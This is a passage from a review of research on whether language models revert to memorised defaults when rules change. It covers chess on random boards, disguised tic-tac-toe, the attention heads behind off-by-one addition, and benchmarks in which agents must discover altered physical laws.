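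Researchers can make chess positions unfamiliar without changing the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) prepared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position that appeared in the database. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, keeping only valid positions in which play could continue. The positions in this third set bear very little resemblance to those in normal play.

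Each model received the position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The researchers measured how often the move was illegal and how much it worsened the player's position. They calculated this loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value, by comparing a chess engine's evaluations before and after the move. The models wrote each move in two notations. The table reports results for the notation that names the starting and ending squares, and its average loss excludes illegal moves.

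| Model | Illegal moves (%): familiar / near / random | Average cost of legal moves: familiar / near / random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 / 82.4 / 95.8 | 54 / 394 / 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 / 28.0 / 67.6 | 36 / 325 / 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 / 21.0 / 65.0 | 26 / 292 / 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 / 0.0 / 12.4 | 9 / 70 / 186 |

On the random boards, even the legal moves of the first three models were no better than legal moves picked at random. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, both at their lowest reasoning settings, followed the same pattern. In the other notation, Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in random ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% includes many answers that reached a length limit, and is 54.3% without them.

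Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as stronger evidence than the poor ones. A good move may be harder to find on a strange board, for people as well as models, and the study had no human players for comparison. But the rules are the same on every board, and checking whether a move is legal takes a limited number of steps and no strategic judgment. Someone who knows the rules should need more time in an odd position but shouldn't break them more often. The researchers cite an experiment in which players had to find a double check on boards that showed letters instead of the usual piece symbols. The players took longer, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This support is indirect because the experiment made only the notation unfamiliar. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of chess research, also treats legality and move quality as separate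 kinds of evidence.

The researchers report that the side to move was in check in 54.0% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, which complicates the comparison. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. Positions in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of all illegal moves on the random boards, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in only about 1% of the others.

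So the random boards did make it harder to find a legal move, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. When GPT-4o wasn't in check, its illegal moves still rose from 32.7% to 51.7% between the second and third sets. However, much of the failure is in noticing a check or answering it.

The researchers also suggest that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge, because it reduced losses by a smaller proportion on random boards than on familiar ones. This seems too strong, since moderate reasoning eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves in the second set and cut them from 65.0% to 12.4% in the third. Reasoning probably helped here because the rules the model knew were still correct, whereas in the rabbit puzzle the remembered solution was wrong.

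The result also means that some of GPT-4's decline on the 2023 swapped-piece openings could have come from the unfamiliar look of the board alone.

### The same game in other words

Unfamiliarity does not always lower performance this much. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) disguises tic-tac-toe in four ways without changing its structure. The mildest version replaces X and O with other letters and leaves out the game's name. In another, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a grid with the rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A third adds 5 to every number and raises the target to 30, and the last presents the 15 version as a story about crossing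 a river in three jumps.

Nine models each played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. The researchers counted how often a model chose a best move, ignoring positions where every move was equally good. The table gives the percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Ordinary | New letters | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
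| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The disguises made almost no difference to the strongest models, and most scores stayed about the same in most versions. But two models lost more than 20 points on the river story, and two others lost around ten points when the target was 30. The disguises also increased token use. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and about 3,600 in the river story.

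Play was steadier still in a variant of Nim where players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. The largest drops came in a version where players add stones up to a target, but GPT-OSS still fell only from 98.0% to 91.7%. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests models on newly generated games, made a much smaller surface change by clarifying a sentence in the rulebook. Across 12 games, the only decisions that changed were one model's bids in an auction.

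The models may have recognised the game, translated the position and remembered what to do, rather than working out their moves afresh. In the "sum to 15" version, five of the six models in the table named tic-tac-toe in more than 90% of their reasoning summaries, and Rada and Lisý accept that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall. Their best evidence against recall is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named the game in only 26% of summaries when the target was 30 and still chose a best move 99.1% of the time. But a model can use its knowledge of a game without naming it. On the river story, Flash Lite named the game in 19% of summaries and played much worse.

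### Changing the surface and changing the rule

In a surface change like these, every state s and action a of the old game has a counterpart in the new one, φ(s) and φ(a), such that

T′(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a),

and winning positions correspond to winning positions. The counterpart of a best move is then also a best move, so a memorised strategy still works for a model that can translate. Good play shows that the model doesn't depend on the usual wording. It can't show that the model would give up the old strategy if that strategy stopped working.

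The rabbit puzzle tests this. Its wording is nearly the same as the original's, so it cues the old solution, which is now wrong. A model could therefore do well on disguised tic-tac-toe and still give the Fibonacci answer to the rabbit puzzle.

Structure alone doesn't always show whether a rule has changed or only the names have. If the stove cools and the refrigerator heats, swapping their names restores the ordinary kitchen. This still counts as a changed rule because "stove" keeps its ordinary associations, and a model that follows them will choose the wrong appliance.

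Neither Jang and colleagues nor Rada and Lisý combined the two kinds of change, but tic-tac-toe would make it easy. Suppose that completing a line now loses. A model could play this reversed game on the usual grid and also as the number game, where holding three numbers that add up to 15 loses. Both forms have the same structure and so require the same amount of looking ahead. Playing the ordinary game in both forms would show how much the number form alone affects the model's play. If, after allowing for that effect, the model played the reversed game worse on the grid than with numbers, the familiar board would probably be causing it to revert to the old strategy. If it did badly in both forms, it might just find the reversed game hard, or it might have recognised tic-tac-toe in the numbers and reverted there as well.

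## Measurements of the computation inside models

A model could follow a changed rule by using a new procedure instead of the default one, or by working out the default answer and then correcting it. Both methods give the same answer when they succeed, so researchers can't distinguish them by test scores and have to measure or alter the computation inside the model.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tests models on off-by-one addition. The prompt gives examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then a new sum such as 3+3. It never states the rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The correct answer under the new rule is 7, whereas a model that reverts to ordinary addition answers 6. All six models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, could follow the new rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly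 perfect with eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples in this test, so the models couldn't copy it.

### Path patching

Most of the detailed measurements are of Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers with 16 attention heads each. At each position in the text, an attention head adds information from that position and earlier ones to a running total. A feed-forward block in each layer then transforms the total. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

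Path patching finds the heads that cause a particular behaviour. The researchers ran Gemma on two prompts that were identical except that the example answers were ordinary sums in one and off-by-one sums in the other. They took a head's output from the ordinary run and put it into the off-by-one run, letting it affect only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the input to another head. If the answer to 3+3 moved from 7 toward 6, that head had helped add the extra one. They started from the final logits and worked backwards, using the heads they found as the next targets.

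To measure the effect, let d be the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. The relative logit difference is

r = (d_patched − d_off-by-one) / (d_off-by-one − d_ordinary).

An r of 0% means that the swap changed nothing, and −100% means that it moved d all the way to its value in the ordinary run. In the paper's evaluation, d averaged 7.17 in the ordinary run and −1.26 in the off-by-one run. A swap that brought d to zero, making 6 and 7 equally likely, would therefore have an r of only about −15%, so the answer changes well before the midpoint of the scale. Ye and colleagues kept heads with an effect larger than 2% in either direction. One head in layer 39 had an r of −27%.

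### The heads behind the extra one

The search found 18 heads in three groups. The layers are numbered from 0 to 41.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8, in layers 29–38 | At each example answer, drawing on the "=" before it | Record that the answer differs from the expected one |
| Function-induction heads | 6, in layers 25–39 | At the final "=", drawing on the example answers | Add one to the new sum |
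| Consolidation heads | 4, in layers 40–41 | Mostly within the current position | Settle the final answer |

Ye and colleagues propose that when Gemma reads "1+1=", its early layers prepare 2 as the next token, but the next token in the prompt is 3. In their account, the previous-token heads combine information from these two positions and record the mismatch. At the end of the prompt, the function-induction heads retrieve this record and increase the new answer by one. These heads resemble induction heads, which help a model repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same word, but they carry over an operation rather than a token.

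The account does not fully explain one of the function-induction heads, which is in layer 25. A head can use only what earlier layers have produced, and the previous-token heads begin in layer 29, so this head must get its information from somewhere other than them.

### Removing the correction

With 16 examples, Gemma got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function-induction heads with those from the ordinary run, its accuracy fell to 0%, and it gave the ordinary sum every time. Setting the six heads' outputs to zero had the same effect, which suggests that the drop did not depend on the replacement outputs favouring the ordinary answer. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

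This shows that the ordinary answer doesn't depend on those heads, but not yet that Gemma corrects that answer, because the heads could instead switch on a different method of adding. To see what the heads contribute, Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a prompt with no sums in it, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". Gemma would normally continue with 3, but the added outputs shifted its scores toward 4, with a similar effect for other digits. The heads therefore seem to carry the operation "add one". Each contributes a different part of it. For example, one raises the score of the next digit, while another raises the scores of all larger digits.

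The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to the running total at an earlier layer, to see which answer the model favours at that layer. The ordinary and off-by-one runs began to differ clearly only after layer 25, which also fits a late correction.

So in this task, Gemma appears to compute the default answer and then correct it. But the 18 heads are only part of the mechanism. With the other heads knocked out, d averaged 0.56, which is 78.4% of the way from the ordinary value to the off-by-one value. It was still positive, so on average 6 remained slightly ahead of 7. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, enough to put 7 just ahead. Ye and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks for later work, although their early tests suggested that these matter too.

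### Other tasks and models

The same heads help Gemma with other small shifts. The researchers had it add two to each sum, answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, and move letters two places along the alphabet. Removing the six heads lowered accuracy on all three tasks, and Gemma gave the ordinary answer more often. It still got 12% of the shifted multiple-choice questions and 36% of the letter shifts right, but removing three weaker heads as well brought both scores to about zero.

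Addition in base 8 also uses these heads, though Gemma does it badly. Gemma was given 32 examples of two-digit sums and had to work out the rule from them. For the sums in this test, the base-8 answer is the same as the base-10 answer if the units digits add up to less than 8, and 2 higher otherwise. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. The table shows Gemma's results in 100 trials of each kind.

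| Units digits add up to | Required change to the base-10 answer | Changed the right digits, or rightly left both alone | Gave the base-10 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | None | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | Both digits | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | Units digit only | 14 | 83 |

After the researchers removed the six heads, Gemma gave the base-10 answer in all 300 trials, so its few earlier corrections depended on these heads. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma can infer "add 2" but struggles to infer when to apply it. GPT-4 did far better in base 8 when Wu and colleagues stated the base, so it may have used another method.

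The researchers found the same three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, although the evidence for consolidation heads in Mistral was weaker. Removing the function-induction heads made all three models return to ordinary addition. In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding two than adding one, which may be why the model got only 6% of single-digit problems right.

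Learning to add doesn't by itself produce this mechanism. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer models from scratch on ordinary addition, and the models scored 98.3% on it but 0.7% on off-by-one sums, even with five examples in the prompt. When half the training sums were off by one, the models got about half of each kind right, so they apparently hadn't learned to use the examples to tell which rule applied.

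### When a statement contradicts a remembered fact

Knowing the usual answer helps a model give an answer that is one more than usual. But a prompt that says the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo supplies the new answer directly, so the model doesn't need to recall Paris first. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied prompts like this in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, using models that accept both text and images. The question either named its subject or showed a picture of it. They used only subjects the model recognised and facts it knew.

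When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3 12B gave the remembered country for 2.2% of buildings named in text and 83.0% of buildings shown in pictures. The gap varied widely between models and questions. Gemma-3 27B showed little difference overall, and Ministral-3 8B gave the remembered country 88.8% of the time even when the question named the building.

Paraselli and colleagues then looked for the cause in three of the smaller models. Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers normally retrieve facts about a named subject. When the researchers stopped attention heads from passing information from the false statement to the subject's name, the models shifted strongly toward the remembered fact. Restoring these blocks' original outputs removed most of this shift. The false statement therefore seems to influence the models largely by suppressing recall.

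Blocking this information made little difference with pictures. This is probably because the models take more layers to recognise a picture, so the statement can't suppress recall in time. To test this, the researchers inserted the picture's representation from a late layer into the first layer. The share of remembered answers then fell to near the level for text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

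These models therefore revert to the default answer for a different reason than Gemma-2 does in arithmetic. They suppress the default too late when working with pictures, whereas in off-by-one addition the default answer remains unless Gemma-2 corrects it.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model favours the answer it remembers or the one in the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Larger models tended to favour the remembered answer more often, but the phrasing of the question could matter much more than size. Qwen3-14B favoured the remembered capital in 0% of cases when a plain question followed the statement, and in 95% when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Perhaps "of course" signals that common knowledge will follow. Testing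 with a single prompt format can therefore be very misleading about how strongly a model favours remembered answers.

Fouilhé and colleagues also used the logit lens and found that the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This is compatible with early suppression, because the lens shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be well after the model has computed it.

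Two replication studies show that an attention head's role can be misread or fail to carry over to other models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, strengthening two heads' attention to the false answer raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions raised it only from 15% to 22%. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that heads of this kind suppress copying in general, even when the prompt states a true fact, so they don't specifically detect falsehoods.

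### What this can explain about reversion

If a model computes the default answer first and then fails to correct it, it outputs the default answer. This would explain why most of Gemma's base-8 mistakes were correct base-10 sums rather than random numbers. The same process might explain why GPT-4 scored below chance when Wu and colleagues rotated the compass, though nobody has traced that computation.

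It also suggests how a model could pass a comprehension check and still revert. The model may have information about the new rule, but that information may affect the answer too little or arrive too late. More examples seem to strengthen the correction, since Gemma's accuracy on off-by-one sums rose from 33% with four examples to 86% with 16. However, removing heads shows only that a missing correction is enough to cause reversion. Researchers could test whether the correction is also missing when an intact model reverts by comparing the heads' outputs in trials where it reverts and trials where it follows the new rule.

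The models in the addition study are small and old by current standards, and the results from Llama 3.1 suggest that larger models may not use equally distinct heads. Gemma was also more accurate when the right answer appeared among the examples, which suggests that it partly relies on copying.

The sums are also very short. The path-patching experiments on Gemma used single-digit numbers, and the model had to make any correction in one pass through its layers. A model that reasons in writing can write the default answer and correct it in the next line, or accept a new rule and abandon it a page later, as in the rabbit puzzle. Measurements at a single "=" can't show how either of these happens.

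Many changed rules differ from the default by more than a small shift. A model can get from 6 to 7 by adding one, but no such adjustment turns an ordinary recipe into the one that works in an altered survival game. Evidence about goals also has to come from other work, such as probes of a navigating agent.

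## Simulated physics in which the agent is asked to find the law

Researchers have also built simulated worlds governed by a hidden law that the agent has to find. In most of these tests, they tell the agent to look for the law, whereas Yang and colleagues let their agents explore altered rooms without a task.

The tests follow much the same procedure. The agent reads a description of the apparatus and the quantities it can set. It chooses values, a simulator computes the result from the hidden law, and the agent reads the numbers. It repeats this until it is satisfied or reaches a limit, often using code to fit formulas. Then it submits an equation or a short program, and sometimes an explanation in words.

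Suppose a simulator sets the force between two masses to F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5 instead of Newton's F = Gm₁m₂/r². An agent measures the force at a distance of 1 and then at 4. Under Newton's law the second force would be a sixteenth of the first, but the simulator returns an eighth. The agent can estimate the exponent as log 8 / log 4, which is 1.5. If it submits the inverse-square law with a different constant, it has reverted to Newton's exponent even though its own data contradict that exponent.

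### Real laws under neutral names

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, did not change the laws but varied what the agent knew about them. They built a simulator for each of 97 physics problems whose solutions are equations. An agent could run up to 100 experiments. The information it was given ranged from a full description of the situation to only variables with names like var_1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

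| What the agent can read | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation, the meaning of each variable and its usual name | 66.0 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Meanings and usual names | 49.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Usual names only | 36.1 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
| Neutral names only | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.4 |

Gemini and o4-mini succeeded less than half as often without the descriptions. They partly made up for the missing knowledge by running more experiments. On the problems it solved, o4-mini ran an average of 7 experiments with the full description and 20 with neutral names. Both models solved problems with ten or more variables only when they had the full description. Claude's low scores are harder to interpret because it had a limit of 5,000 tokens, while the other two had 50,000.

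These results show how much a model gains from recognising a problem. They can't show reversion, because the laws are real and what the model remembers about them is correct. However, a model sometimes solved a problem under neutral names and failed it when given more information. Familiar labels may occasionally mislead a model, though chance could also produce this pattern.

### Altered laws

To make prior knowledge wrong, researchers have to change the law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) does this in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the altered law of gravity above as an example of NewtonBench's method. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) points out that the changes keep the units consistent. In the gravity example, G′ therefore has different units from G.

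Each area has 27 tasks, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), one for each combination of three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of system complexity. In the simplest system, the experiment measures the hidden law directly. In the others, the law is one part of a larger apparatus whose remaining equations the agent knows, so the agent has to work backwards from the final reading.

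*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the agent knows from the start which variables matter, which makes the task easier. The main score, symbolic accuracy, also does not depend on the values of constants, so an agent that finds the exponent 1.5 but gets G′ wrong still passes.

According to a third-party summary of *NewtonBench*, GPT-5 scored highest of the 11 models tested, with 75.9% overall and 40.3% on complex systems. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models scored roughly 30% on its complex tasks and that slight measurement noise halved performance. The two figures for complex tasks may average over different models or tasks. Both suggest that agents often find a simple altered law when they can measure it directly but have much more trouble when it is part of a larger system.

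An agent that has found a law must also keep using it. A diagnostic from June 2026 splits the work into four stages, in which a model infers the rules of a world, writes them down, makes predictions and reviews its earlier answers. In one of its worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so an object moves only while something pushes it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in an invented world with four areas of altered physics.

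In the invented world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to an ordinary formula in the middle of a calculation. They did this even though they had apparently grasped the general behaviour of the new world. When reviewing their own work, the models reported no error in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one.

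### Worlds with unseen parts

Wiemann and colleagues object that in earlier tests the agent was mostly told which quantities to look at, whereas scientists often have to find that out. They built 22 worlds of moving particles. In some, a force fades unusually fast with distance or reverses over time, and in others unseen particles pull on the visible ones, much as dark matter does. The agent adds test particles, sets their positions, velocities and charges, and chooses when to measure them. It gets back slightly noisy tracks. The agent is warned in the prompt that the laws may differ from those of our universe.

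At the end, the agent submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. It passes a world if the program's prediction error is below 10% of the natural spread of the tracks and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation against a human-written rubric.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. With five attempts, Claude passed half of the worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%. None of the other nine models got above 9.1% even then. The paper's summary that the strongest agents pass half of the worlds therefore applies only to Claude Opus 4.7 with five attempts per world.

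The study's distinctive control replaces the agent's experiments with random ones. The agent still sees the results and proposes laws, so the difference in score measures how well it chooses experiments. Both leading models did better with their own experiments than with random ones, while the open models did about equally well with either. Claude also kept improving when given more rounds. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, although its predictions became more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a kind of law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

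An agent that settles early on a familiar kind of law would behave like this, but so would one that settles early on any law. There are no versions of these worlds with ordinary physics for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores how often the agents went wrong by assuming everyday physics. Many failures seem to have a simpler cause. One agent missed a force that changed over time because it measured the particles at too few moments.

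### A published formula with a new term

Huang and colleagues directly measured whether the models knew the original formulas. Their 118 problems come from current research in six disciplines. For each problem, they took a published formula and changed its structure in a scientifically plausible way, for example by adding a term to a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. They built a simulator by fitting the altered formula to the real data and adding realistic noise. The agent queried the simulator and then submitted a formula. The agent scored 0.5 for recovering the published form, 0.75 for most of the added structure and 1 for all of it.

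GPT-6 averaged 72.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.7% and GPT-5.5 with 58.3%. Ten of the other eleven models scored between 42% and 53%. An agent that always submitted the published formula would score 50%, so these averages overstate how much the models discovered. GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of problems.

To find out which published formulas the models had memorised, the researchers gave them only the input and output variables and asked for the formula five times. They counted a formula as known if at least three answers matched it. All fourteen models knew the formula for 11 problems, and none knew it for 46. The models recovered at least the published form in 92% of runs on the first group and 61% on the second. They recovered the complete altered law in 12–13% of runs on both.

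The overall figures show no sign that knowing the old formula made the altered law harder to find, since complete recoveries were no less common on problems where every model knew the formula. But knowing it also gives the agent a head start, because the altered law contains much of the old formula, and this could hide some harm. Among the runs that got at least as far as the published form, about 14% found the whole law where every model knew the formula, and about 20% where none did. The difference could be a small effect of familiarity. It could also be a selection effect, since an agent that rebuilds an unknown formula from data is probably already doing well on that problem.

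### Pairs of real and altered laws

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison by pairing each real law with an altered one. Both versions have the same inputs, ranges and measurements, and differ only in the law that produces the results. The researchers checked that each law fails when tested on its partner's data, so an agent can't pass in the altered world by submitting the real law.

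Of the 44 pairs, 20 start from classic laws such as Coulomb's, Boyle's and Kepler's. The other 24 start from relations in papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, which the researchers chose to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training.

One of the recent relations is simple enough to work through. It connects a normalised entropy y with a quantity γ, which the agent can set anywhere from 0.5 to 2:

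y = 12[1 + 0.125(γ − 1)].

The altered version replaces γ with γ²:

y′ = 12[1 + 0.125(γ² − 1)].

| γ | Real law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 10.875 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

An experiment at γ = 1 can't separate the two, but one at γ = 2 separates them easily.

Agents face each law in two kinds of task. In identification, the agent receives both laws combined into one formula,

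G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x),

where g is the real law, g′ is the altered one, and s is 0 or 1. The agent only has to work out s. If it measures 16.5 at γ = 2, then s must be 1. In discovery, it receives no candidate formulas and has to construct one itself.

Each task runs under three protocols. In *prior-only*, the agent gets no data and answers from the description. In *fixed*, it gets a preset batch of observations, four in the main results. In *adaptive*, it chooses its own experiments and decides when to stop. Before each experiment, it must state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the result each predicts. It may submit an answer only once its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a threshold.

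Zhao and colleagues score the submitted formula ĝ on inputs that the agent never tested. The error on one measurement, in units of the allowed tolerance, is

e = |ĝ(x) − g(x)| / (a + λ|g(x)|),

where g is now whichever law governs that world, a is the absolute tolerance and λ the relative one. The prediction score is

S = 1 / (1 + mean of e).

A perfect formula scores 1, and one whose average error equals the tolerance scores 0.5. Suppose the tolerance were 0.1 at every point and an agent submitted the real entropy law in the altered world. At the three points in the table above, its errors would be 3.75, 0 and 30 times the tolerance. The mean is 11.25, so S would be about 0.08.

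An agent meets the weak standard for success if it follows the protocol and all its test predictions are within the tolerance. It meets the strict standard if its formula also matches the true expression exactly.

### Results by model

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models, with three attempts at each task. The first table covers the classic laws. Each cell shows the weak success rate followed by the strict success rate, in per cent.

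| Model | Real law, discovery, fixed | Altered law, identification, fixed | Altered law, discovery, fixed | Altered law, discovery, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 / 66.7 | 100.0 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 95.0 / 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 / 65.0 | 100.0 / 96.7 | 18.3 / 0.0 | 63.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100.0 / 60.0 | 95.0 / 85.0 | 15.0 / 0.0 | 35.0 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.7 / 55.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 | 15.0 / 0.0 | 28.3 / 0.0 |
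| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 / 63.3 | 100.0 / 95.0 | 18.3 / 0.0 | 85.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 86.7 / 53.3 | 58.3 / 48.3 | 16.7 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 0.0 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3 / 41.7 | 38.3 / 36.7 | 10.0 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 78.3 / 48.3 | 40.0 / 38.3 | 10.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 21.7 / 18.3 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The second covers discovery with the recent relations.

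| Model | Real law, fixed | Altered law, fixed | Real law, adaptive | Altered law, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.3 / 20.8 | 41.7 / 9.7 | 100.0 / 19.4 | 98.6 / 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.8 / 20.8 | 36.1 / 11.1 | 90.3 / 20.8 | 73.6 / 13.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.9 / 20.8 | 30.6 / 8.3 | 26.4 / 6.9 | 5.6 / 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.2 / 18.1 | 29.2 / 11.1 | 36.1 / 11.1 | 22.2 / 8.3 |
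| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 / 19.4 | 29.2 / 9.7 | 84.7 / 18.1 | 68.1 / 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 45.8 / 12.5 | 27.8 / 9.7 | 36.1 / 9.7 | 22.2 / 11.1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 31.9 / 13.9 | 12.5 / 5.6 | 25.0 / 12.5 | 8.3 / 4.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 19.4 / 13.9 | 11.1 / 6.9 | 11.1 / 6.9 | 9.7 / 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 25.0 / 12.5 | 13.9 / 5.6 | 9.7 / 6.9 | 4.2 / 2.8 |

The averages in the paper's text do not match its results table. For discovery with fixed observations, the text gives average strict success across all nine models as 58.6% on the real classic laws, 21.3% on the real recent relations and 8.9% on the altered recent relations. The nine results in the table average 52.4%, 17.0% and 8.6%. The five OpenAI models alone average 62.0%, 20.0% and 10.0%, which doesn't match the text either. The text may describe an earlier set of runs. Either way, the three conditions rank in the same order, and no model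 recovered any altered classic law exactly from four fixed observations, which is the most striking result.

Adaptive experimentation helped the strongest models a great deal and often hurt the others. Some of the harm may come from the protocol, which requires several forecasts for every experiment and automatically fails an agent that breaks the stopping rule, however good its formula. Qwen3.6 Plus passed 41.7% of identification tasks for the real classic laws when given fixed observations, but 1.7% when it had to run the experiments. The real law is the obvious guess in those tasks, so the drop probably wasn't caused by a misunderstanding of physics.

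Models often gave good explanations alongside bad formulas. On the altered recent relations, GPT-5.6 Terra's adaptive runs scored 0.815 out of 1 for explanation, but only 5.6% of them met even the weak standard. The explanation rubric gives credit for describing the direction of an effect, so this result resembles the F = mv diagnostic, where models got directions right and amounts wrong. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, also one of the models tested.

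### Recognising a law and inventing one

With four observations of each altered classic law, GPT-5.6 Sol met the weak standard in every identification task and in 18.3% of discovery tasks on the same laws. In identification, the agent chooses between two values of s, and one good measurement can settle the choice. GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of identification tasks for the recent relations after a single experiment. In discovery, the agent has to think of the right formula before testing it, and the number of possible formulas is practically unlimited.

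Discovery took correspondingly more data. For the altered recent relations, most successful adaptive runs used between 9 and 64 experiments. With a limit of eight observations, Astra met the weak standard in 65.3% of tasks when the researchers had chosen the observations and 30.6% when it chose its own. Its 98.6% success rate with no limit is therefore due largely to the amount of data, and doesn't show that it chose its experiments especially well.

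The strongest models rarely wrote down an altered law, even when they could predict its results. Astra met the weak standard in 95% of its adaptive runs on altered classic laws and the strict standard in 1.7% (one run in 60). Zhao and colleagues report that powerful models tend to fit the data with polynomials. A polynomial can stay within the tolerance over the tested range without matching the law's form, and it may fail badly outside that range.

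Agents sometimes find a good formula but fail to recognise it. Huang and colleagues also had agents fit formulas to fixed scientific data, and scored the formulas the agents tried along the way. Weaker models often tried formulas as good as those of the leading models, then submitted worse ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt beat its final answer by an average of 0.14, compared with 0.03–0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

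### Whether familiar laws are a burden

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar priors are a burden, and suggest that they may keep models from accepting altered laws. The models had no strict success on the altered classic laws, but most of this failure probably has other causes, so it supports the claim less strongly than it appears to.

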